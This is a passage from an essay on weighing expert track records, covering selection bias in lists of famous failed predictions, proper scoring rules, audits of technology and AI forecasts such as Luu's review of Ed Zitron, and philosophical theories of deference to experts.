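Out of 1,000 judgments, the better field makes 50 errors and gets 950 right. On average, 5 of the errors and 0.95 of the successes become famous, so 84% of its famous judgments are failures. The worse field makes 400 errors and gets 600 right, which yields an average of 40 famous failures and 0.6 famous successes, or 98.5% failures. The worse field errs eight times as often, but both fields' famous judgments are mostly failures.

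Suppose a listener can't tell which field she is dealing with, and the next entry she reads on the list is a failure. The likelihood ratio is 98.5% divided by 84%, or about 1.17. If her credence that this was the worse field started at 50%, it should rise to 54%. If she had instead drawn a judgment at random from the field's whole record and found an error, the ratio would have been 8 and her credence would have risen to 89%.

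She would learn much more from a famous success than from another failure. Famous successes make up 16% of the better field's list and 1.5% of the worse field's, so one success favours the better field by almost 11 to 1.

The result depends on how strongly fame favours errors:

| How many times likelier an error is to become famous | Failures on the better field's list | Failures on the worse field's list | Likelihood ratio of one more failure |
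|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| 10 | 34% | 87% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 84% | 98.5% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.9% | 1.02 |

The figure of 100 is an assumption, but a plausible one. The newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues studied was about 12 times as likely to report a given homicide as a given suicide. If journalists are 10 times as likely to report an expert's error as a success, and writers who later take anecdotes from old newspapers have the same preference, an error is 100 times as likely to be retold. If someone collects only failures, the figure is infinite. Every field's list is then 100% failures, so another entry is no evidence about how reliable the field's experts are.

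The number of famous failures can still be informative if the listener knows roughly how many judgments the experts made and how likely an error is to become famous. In the example, 1,000 judgments lead to about 5 famous failures in the better field and 40 in the worse one, but the better field would also produce about 40 from 8,000 judgments. Counting works for airline crashes because regulators know roughly how many flights take off and nearly every fatal airliner crash makes the news. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the claims that experts reject.

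The founders of AI come closer to meeting these conditions. Only a few people led the field in the 1950s and 1960s, so Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky make up a sizeable share of the founders. Their failed forecasts are decent evidence that the founders as a group were too optimistic about dates. Two equally famous failures among today's many thousands of AI researchers would be much weaker evidence about the group.

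### Claims that experts rejected correctly

The likelihood ratio of a rejection depends on the *false dismissal rate*, which is the share of true claims that an expert rejects, and the *correct dismissal rate*, which is the share of false claims that she rejects. Lists of blunders leave out the false claims that experts correctly rejected.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching a faint light grow slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect. Others couldn't find it, including Lord Kelvin, who had been so wrong about the age of the Sun. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays. Blondlot kept reporting the same measurements. The episode counts in favour of the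 physicists who doubted N-rays, but many of Blondlot's colleagues had accepted them.

Cold fusion divided experts by discipline. On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, both established electrochemists, told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Physicists pointed out that ordinary fusion producing the heat they reported would also have released enough neutrons to kill the people in the room. Within six weeks most of the leading speakers at a physics meeting in Baltimore had dismissed the claim. Google later funded about thirty researchers to re-examine it, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they found no evidence of the effect.

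In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers reporting that a material called LK-99 could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at room temperature and normal pressure. Specialists voiced doubts within days, while videos of partly floating samples spread online. By mid-August other laboratories had traced much of the evidence to a copper sulphide impurity, whose resistance drops sharply near the temperature the team had highlighted.

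Specialists in superconductivity have also accepted a startling claim that was true. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity in a ceramic at a higher temperature than in any material then known. Other laboratories confirmed it within months, and the two won the Nobel Prize in 1987. The field has made mistakes too. *Nature* published two claims of room-temperature superconductivity from Ranga Dias's group, in 2020 and 2023, and later retracted both. But someone who followed the specialists would have been right about both the ceramic and LK-99, and she could not have predicted that from a list of expert blunders.

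N-rays, cold fusion and LK-99 are famous examples of claims that experts correctly dismissed. Comparing them with famous expert blunders doesn't remove the selection bias, because both lists are hand-picked. A more typical correct dismissal is a patent application that an examiner rejected and nobody heard of again. To estimate how often experts are right or wrong to dismiss claims, someone has to collect the claims before knowing how they turn out.

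### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated an argument with the same structure for decades. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan attacked the view that a theory's success is a good sign of its truth. He listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including phlogiston, the ether and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. He guessed that for every successful past theory we still think describes something real, one could find half a dozen that we think do not. People infer from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument called the *pessimistic induction*.

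Peter Lewis replied in *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy* (2001) that Laudan's ratio of six false successful theories to each true one could be right even if success is a good sign of truth. Lewis compares success to a medical test. When a disease is rare, most positive results are false alarms even if the test is good. Suppose that science once had 10 true theories, all successful, and 1,000 false ones, of which 6% were successful. There would then be 60 false successful theories and 10 true ones, which matches Laudan's ratio, although success was misleading about only 6% of the false theories. If half of today's theories are true, the same test implies that 94% of the successful ones are true. To show that success is a poor guide, Laudan needed to know what share of false theories succeed, but his list leaves out the false theories that were unsuccessful.

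P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender apply this objection to both sides in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004). Laudan's opponents argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Magnus and Callender say that this argument also depends on what share of candidate theories were true to begin with, and that nobody can find this out. They recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular theories, such as arguments about whether there is good evidence for atoms.

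Juha Saatsi answered in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (2005) that Laudan was not estimating a rate. Saatsi read the abandoned theories as counterexamples to the claim that truth explains success, and base rates don't matter to a counterexample. That may clear Laudan of the fallacy, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust an expert. Kelvin and Newcomb are counterexamples to the claim that confident experts are never wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Their mistakes don't show how much to discount an expert's rejection.

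Kyle Stanford's version, which generalises about scientists instead of theories, is more useful here. *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists repeatedly thought they had ruled out the alternatives when they had not even conceived of the theory that would later be accepted. Kelvin did this when he calculated the Sun's age without nuclear fusion. This pattern is a reason for caution when an expert argues that no known method can do something and concludes that nothing will, as some AI sceptics do. How much caution it justifies still depends on how often such conclusions turn out to be wrong, and many things that no known method could do in 1900 remain out of reach.

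The age of the examples also matters. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that Laudan drew his examples from a small, early part of science, since by his estimate at least 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and the best theories of that period have mostly survived. K. Brad Wray answers that recent theories have had less time to fail. Wray's point also applies to AI forecasts, since many long-range ones can't be judged right or wrong yet.

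### How predictions get into a collection

Patrick Grady's *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, also known as Boys Who Cried AI, says in its preface that readers should view present predictions in the context of the incorrect ones it collects. But because the *Archive* excludes forecasts that came true, each failure in it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 in the model.

Boys Who Cried AI also sometimes judges forecasts more harshly than they deserve. Its *Methodology & scope* page requires a prediction to name a year or a short window. But the *Archive* includes a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably automate any mental task taking less than a second, "either now or in the near future", gives it a deadline of 2021, and marks it incorrect. I. J. Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the century gets the same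 mark as Simon's unhedged prediction of a chess champion in ten years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists "the loudest public predictions about AI" and includes them whether or not they come true. By 4 September it had graded 5 of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Calling it a hit is generous, because Yudkowsky had committed himself only to a probability above 16%, against Christiano's figure of below 8%.

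Because hits can get onto the list, the Ledger's score carries some information, but which field it favours depends on how the loudest forecasts differ from the rest. The two imaginary fields show this if the five forecasts are treated as independent. If loud forecasts were a fair sample, one hit and four misses would favour the field with the 40% error rate by about 2,600 to 1. If errors were 100 times as likely as hits to get onto the list, the same score would favour the field with the 5% error rate by nearly 6 to 1, because hits would make up a much smaller share of the worse field's list.

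The true figure is unknown, but it is probably above 1. The Ledger added Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists in June 2026, five years after the deadline it lists for the forecast. By then, the forecast was already famous for being wrong.

Combining collections doesn't solve the problem, because they share entries. Both the *Archive* and the Ledger include Hinton's forecast and Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, also includes Musk's forecast, so a reader of all three could easily count that mistake three times.

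Taylor grades 12 predictions about 2025 and finds one correct and one partly correct. Nearly all the misses overestimated AI, though Taylor's own was an exception. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, a selection effect unrelated to memory. People who expect next year to be much like this one seldom announce it. The misses are therefore stronger evidence about people who make bold short-range forecasts than about AI researchers in general.

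Choosing the predictions before their outcomes are known avoids selection by outcome. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them all. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its authors choose what to predict and grade the results themselves, so the score may overstate their skill, but they can't quietly leave out hits or misses.

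Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh did not have such a list when they chose five famous AI predictions to study, and a reader of an online version objected to this. The reader wrote that they had presumably included Hubert Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right. Outsiders who make a startling claim and turn out to be right become famous, and so do groups of experts who are spectacularly wrong. If some experts had met in the 1960s and made cautious forecasts, hardly anyone would know about it.

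If the reader is right, fame makes outsiders look more reliable than they are and experts look less reliable, so the model applies to outsiders in reverse. Suppose outsiders are right only 5% of the time, but their successes are 100 times as likely as their errors to become famous. Then 84% of their famous cases would be successes.

The person who replied accepted the point, but added that overconfidence is almost universal and also appears in samples that weren't selected for fame, such as conference polls. Polls are better evidence because they include cautious answers along with bold ones. But they can also show that the forecasts people quote, such as Minsky's and Simon's, were untypical. In the 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reports, the computer scientists who expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, as it has, outnumbered those who expected it within 20.

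## Scoring a whole record instead of its worst entries

Scoring everything an expert has predicted, including the forecasts that everyone has forgotten, takes five steps:

1. Choose claims by a rule that has nothing to do with outcomes, such as every prediction in her columns from 2023.
2. For each claim, write down what would make it true, by what date, and who decides.
3. Record the probability she gave. If she used only words, fix a number for each phrase before scoring anything.
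4. Score every claim.
5. Score a simple rule and some rival advisers on the same claims.

The second step rules out a lot of what experts say. In a 2012 review for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, Carie Mullins warned against forecasts that lack dates, measurements or testable events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Scorers should report how many claims they dropped for this reason. Otherwise an expert who is nearly always vague can earn a good score from a few precise claims.

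The resolution rules also affect the score. The State of AI Report scores its own forecasts at 48% if partly right ones count for nothing, and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

### Two ways to score a probability

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

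The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over all the claims. Lower is again better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The score has no upper limit, so a single 0% forecast for an event that happens makes the forecaster's average infinite.

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. If she thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.21. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30. Counting hits isn't proper, because if any forecast on the correct side of 50% counts as right, she gets as much credit for saying 1% as for saying 30%.

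### A calibrated sceptic

Suppose a sceptic hears 100 claims about coming breakthroughs and gives each one a 5% chance. If five come true, she is perfectly calibrated, even though she told people five times that something almost certainly wouldn't happen and it did. An article that covered only those five cases could make her look like a poor forecaster.

Her Brier score is (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) ÷ 100, or 0.0475. Other people could have judged the same 100 claims differently:

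| Probabilities stated | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every claim | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 0% for every claim | 0.05 | infinite |
| One in a million for every claim | 0.05 | 0.691 |
| 30% for every claim | 0.11 | 0.399 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 40% for ten claims, four of which come true, and 1% for the rest | 0.034 | 0.122 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the sceptic from someone who says none of it will ever happen, but the logarithmic score separates them sharply. By that measure, someone who gives every claim one chance in a million does about as badly as someone who says 50% every time. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful when a listener must decide whether to prepare for something unlikely, since 5% might justify preparing and one in a million probably wouldn't. However, one confident mistake, or one claim that the scorer resolved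 wrongly, can dominate a logarithmic score.

The sceptic and the adviser in the last row both put every claim below 50%, so each has five quotable failures. But the adviser gave most of the true claims a much higher probability than the false ones, while the sceptic showed no discrimination, like the forecaster who says 30% every morning. Her five failures don't reveal this weakness, and anyone who knew the base rate could have matched her score. She is still useful to a listener who thought that half of announced breakthroughs succeed.

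Luck can affect the result even with 100 claims. If each claim really has a 5% chance and they are independent, between one and nine will come true about 97% of the time, so eight coming true would not show that the sceptic was overconfident. Claims about AI are also rarely independent. If a single advance makes twenty of them come true together, the sceptic's error is closer to one mistake than to twenty.

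### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

On the five claims that came true, a forecaster who gave every claim a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.49, and the sceptic has 0.90. Over all 100 claims, the sceptic's score is less than half the other forecaster's. Anyone who judges the two by the breakthroughs alone will pick the worse forecaster.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster’s Dilemma*, simulated an extreme version of this. One forecaster knew everything about the next outcome except the random part. A second, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 to the first's forecast, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over 10,000 outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

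Lerch and colleagues say that people judge real forecasters this way too. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before an earthquake in L'Aquila that killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them three years later.

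The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said, as a calibration check does. The false dismissal rate instead groups them by what happened. It can mislead when used alone, because an expert can reduce it to zero by never dismissing anything.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgment. It draws on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The forecasters who had won attention by correctly defying the consensus were the least accurate over the long run. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation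 when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. This can make a successful prediction a bad sign. Suppose the stock market crashes in 5% of years. A careful forecaster predicts 20% of the crashes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other years. A reckless one predicts a crash in half of all years, whatever the evidence. Over a century, the careful forecaster makes about 5 mistakes and the reckless one about 50. But the reckless one had a 50% chance of predicting the most recent crash, against 20% for the careful one, so a correct call is evidence, by 2.5 to 1, that a forecaster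 is reckless.

The same arithmetic weakens the argument from famous failures, because missing the crash favours the careful forecaster by 80 to 50. An expert who failed to foresee a rare breakthrough may have judged it as a good forecaster would, and we can't rule that out from the miss alone.

Judging a celebrated dissenter requires knowing how many other bold predictions they made. A crash follows about half of the careful forecaster's warnings, but only 5% of the reckless forecaster's. Someone who said early on that neural networks would work, against most of the field, deserves credit for that. Whether people should also believe her next unpopular prediction depends on how many others she made that they have forgotten.

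Denrell goes further, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two in a row are more likely a fluke. This claim is too strong to apply to every dissenter. His forecasters were guessing the next value of a published number, and the consensus presumably already reflected most of what anyone knew. A researcher who defends an unpopular theory for twenty years and says what experimental results it predicts has given people much more to check than Sohn did with his observation about jeans.

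### What full records show outside AI

The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known full record of expert forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered about 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

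Being wrong about 15% of "impossible" events is serious overconfidence, but the experts' verdicts were still informative. Most of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, so an answer picked at random would have come true about a third of the time. Someone who heard an expert call an outcome impossible should have lowered her credence in it, though not to zero. But she might have done as well without the expert. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that Tetlock's experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

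Weather forecasters do much better. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters are worse, though, at predicting hail than routine temperature and rain.

Technology forecasts fall in between, and their scores depend heavily on the subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Eight experts who rated the list for Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The successes included satellite broadcasts to people's homes and widespread business use of computers, and the failures included months of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing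 and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%.

Judging Kahn and Wiener's calibration requires knowing how confident they were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 forecasts to come true. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes that to mean probabilities of up to 83%, which implies that they considered the items on the main list likelier still. If they gave each of those items a 90% chance, and about 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 (lower is better). They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. For computing and communication alone, the same 90% would score about 0.17.

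Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether Kahn and Wiener were worse than their contemporaries or the questions were difficult. Many items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were also too vague to judge reliably.

Two later audits of technology forecasts seem to contradict each other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short horizons beat long ones. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which reports those percentages,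 collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found that their average accuracy was 76%.

Much of the gap may come from different rules for what counts as success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Kott and Perconti required only that someone in any advanced country had built and tested the technology or put it on sale by 2020. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2010. Fye and colleagues would count that as a miss, because their window opens in 2014, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit.

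Kott and Perconti's own result also depends on the scoring rule. It rises to 81% if forecasts that were at least half right count as successes, and to 89% if a forecast only has to have named a line of research that is still promising. Their ten assessors were all senior civilian technologists working for the US Army. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", so their figures can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated.

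As Albright also found, accuracy depended on the subject. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technologies averaged 87%, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This gives some reason to trust forecasts about AI that extend a measured trend, but much less reason to trust forecasts of what people will do with the results.

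These audits are more useful for judging enthusiasts than sceptics, because nearly all the forecasts are predictions that something will arrive. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without anyone on their list predicting them, which they call perhaps their most profound limitation. One exception to the run of positive forecasts, which they cite, is a 1981 exercise on mental health care that predicted nine developments would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. This sample is far too small to estimate how often technology experts wrongly dismiss a development, and the argument against sceptics depends on that figure.

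The fifth step of the procedure, comparing advisers, also matters when the choice is between one expert and many. *Predicting Experimental Results* collected forecasts from 208 academic experts about how 15 treatments would perform in an online experiment. The average forecast correlated strongly with the results (0.77) and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. One expert's famous mistake may therefore be weak evidence of what her field as a whole would have predicted.

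### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer an explanation of why weather forecasters do so much better than political experts. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds. They had expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment with regular cues to what will happen, and enough practice in it, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

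A nurse in a neonatal ward has both valid cues and feedback to learn from. Researchers found that experienced nurses could spot dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but has few valid cues, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One physician in the early twentieth century often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches seemed to be confirmed because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease.

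The psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions along similar lines in 1992. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing fraud.

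AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too. An engineer who trains models can often learn within days whether a change has helped, but gets almost no feedback on forecasts of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concluded that AI timelines resemble the subjects on which experts predict badly, but added that experts fail at particular kinds of prediction, not all kinds (physicists predicted the Higgs boson, for example).

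Experts often can't tell when they have crossed from one kind of task to the other. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. So an AI researcher's confident tone is poor evidence that her forecast comes from the part of her work where she has skill.

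The two conditions apply to intuition, but experts also reject claims by argument. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without having practised on one. If an AI sceptic gives an argument, people can check its premises, but if she relies on her feel for the field, they need to know how often it has been tested. In either case, a long enough record is better evidence than guesses based on her profession. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological traits help predict who will forecast well when little other information exists, but past performance becomes the stronger predictor as results accumulate.

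### An audit of one AI critic

The writer Ed Zitron argues that generative AI is a bubble and that its products barely improve. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, whom he had found to be the most widely cited AI sceptic.

Luu started from a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failures, and worried that its author had picked out his worst predictions. In an earlier audit of futurists, Luu had taken the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and read whole books. Luu thought Zitron repeats himself too much for the same approach to work well, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of his predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu disagreed with some of ChatGPT's readings, and removed predictions that nobody could test or that were bound to come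 true.

This is much better than collecting blunders, but not as good as choosing a sample blind. ChatGPT may have favoured predictions that people had already argued about online, which are likely to be the embarrassing ones. Luu also decided what to remove after the outcomes were known.

One of those decisions could have gone the other way. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, but the Reddit post said he had predicted that it would collapse within 12 to 24 months. OpenAI raised the money. Luu left the prediction out instead of counting it as a hit, because a company that spends more than it earns has to either raise money or collapse.

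The decision is reasonable because many near-certain predictions can hide failures in an average Brier score. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions at 99% and all ten fail, but she also makes 990 trivial ones at 99.99% and all of those come true. Her average is 0.0098, which looks excellent. Someone who gave the trivial predictions the same 99.99% but gave the bold ones 50% would score better, at 0.0025. Comparing the two scores shows that her record is worse than it looks, without anyone having to decide which predictions are too trivial to include.

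Zitron did very badly on the predictions Luu kept. He called Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that someone should have been fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024 he argued that hallucinations, the false statements language models produce, were as rare as they would ever get, which would have capped performance at that year's level. Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion.

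Luu thinks that some of these statements express a confidence of at least 99.9999%. If so, one mistake adds almost 14 to the total that the logarithmic score averages. But Luu inferred that number from Zitron's rhetoric, and Zitron might say that he was exaggerating for effect. Reading his strongest language as 95% confidence would be more generous, and he would still look badly overconfident if most of the predictions failed.

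Luu judges the reasoning separately from the outcome, because luck can make a well-reasoned forecast fail or a badly reasoned one come true. The outcome alone doesn't settle much about Zitron's claim that Meta is dying, since a defender could say it just hasn't died yet. But his evidence was an apparent drop in Facebook's users, which seems to have come from an outside tracking firm, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. Luu also points out that two of Zitron's claims conflict. If Google is so desperate for growth that it puts AI into everything, it should have no trouble finding 500 million people to use Gemini.

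A forecaster's reasoning can help listeners judge the next prediction, which a handful of outcomes often can't do. But hindsight can make a failed argument look worse than it was. Luu partly answers this concern in the case of hallucinations, having written in 2024 that a program could catch many of a model's coding errors by running the code and retrying until the tests passed. Luu also expects the audit to contain errors, and has already corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron meant.

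The audit gives good reason to discount what Zitron says about AI progress. It doesn't justify discounting AI sceptics in general, because Luu chose him for his fame, and his blunt, angry certainty helped make him famous. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* criticises the press for continuing to interview him when better-qualified and more accurate critics are available. An audit of a famous enthusiast could be equally damning, and most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded were too optimistic about AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies a similar method to someone who warns of AI risk, and its author also came to think the record was worse than its reputation.

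Luu's audit also includes few rival forecasts on the same questions. One was Google's forecast for Gemini, which was far more accurate than Zitron's. But it is in the sample because Zitron attacked it, so it isn't a fair test of how well AI companies predict their own growth. Most of the predictions Luu found from after November 2025 were untestable or too early to judge.

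## Turning a record into a weight

An audit like Dan Luu's can show that a critic has often been wrong, but how much credence a reader should give the critic's next claim depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with and how often the critic rejects true claims compared with false ones.

### Evidence a novice can use

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who can't judge a subject herself can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence:

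1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. how other experts rate their competence, including through degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest on statements that only specialists can check. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts that as some sign of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may come from practice at debating. Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But sometimes both experts have something to gain, or their whole field shares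 a bias.

Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. More generally, Goldman proves with likelihood ratios that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she has an 80% chance of agreeing with him whether he is right or wrong, her agreement adds no evidence.

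Suppose three experts reject a claim that has a 10% chance of being true, and each rejects 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. The chance that the claim is true falls to 0.4% if they judged it independently, but only to 3.6% if two of them copied the third.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can score the experts without already knowing the right answers, he argues, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only specialists can answer today. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such answers right probably has knowledge that the novice lacks, especially if guessing would rarely work. Guessing would rarely land a spacecraft on the Moon, for example, because nearly all the possible ways to try it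 fail.

Records can also support the other kinds of evidence. Once a novice has verified a few experts from their records, she has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend. Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally be able to find a record, and a juror can't go looking for one.

### What deferring commits you to

In the simplest theory of deference, you adopt the expert's credence as your own. If your weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so do you. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes this as P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H), where P are your credences, P′ are the forecaster's, and H is any claim about the weather.

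Deferring in this way means trusting both her information and her judgment. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a database expert, who knows more than you, from an analyst expert, who is better at working out what the evidence supports. You may need only one kind of expertise. Elga imagines that you have secretly seeded the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You may still trust her judgment, but you should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a *guru*, and replaces P′(H) in the formula with P′(H | X), where X is your extra information.

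The same correction applies to old forecasts. Someone reading a researcher's 2023 estimate of what AI will do by 2030 has seen three years of progress that the researcher had not. The reader should ask what the researcher would have said with that information.

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. For example, if your weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. Elga gives no general rule for how far to defer to someone whose judgment is good but imperfect, because the answer depends so much on the subject.

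Suppose you think a friend judges evidence as well as you do, and the two of you then disagree about a long series of questions. If you assume that she made most of the mistakes, you will conclude that you are the better judge without having checked a single answer. Elga calls this absurd. An AI enthusiast does the same thing by marking a sceptic wrong on every question they dispute. A sceptic's answer should count as a miss only if events, or some other independent check, have shown it to be wrong.

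Adopting an expert's credences causes a problem when the expert is unsure of her own expertise. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts *modest*. Suppose she is only 70% sure that her credences are the ones to follow. If you assume that they are, you are certain of something she is only 70% sure of, so your credences don't match hers. Some philosophers therefore recommend adopting the credences she would have if she learned that hers were the ones to follow.

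Dorst and colleagues show that this repaired rule is too weak. In their example, you give each of two possibilities 50%. The expert gives 20% to whichever is true and 80% to the other. If someone told her those were the right credences to follow, she could work out which possibility was true. The rule therefore counts you as deferring to her, even though you would lose every time if you let her bet for you.

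Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use her credences than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to what they call *total trust*, which means that if you learn that her estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate also becomes at least that number. It is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every measure of accuracy in a broad class.

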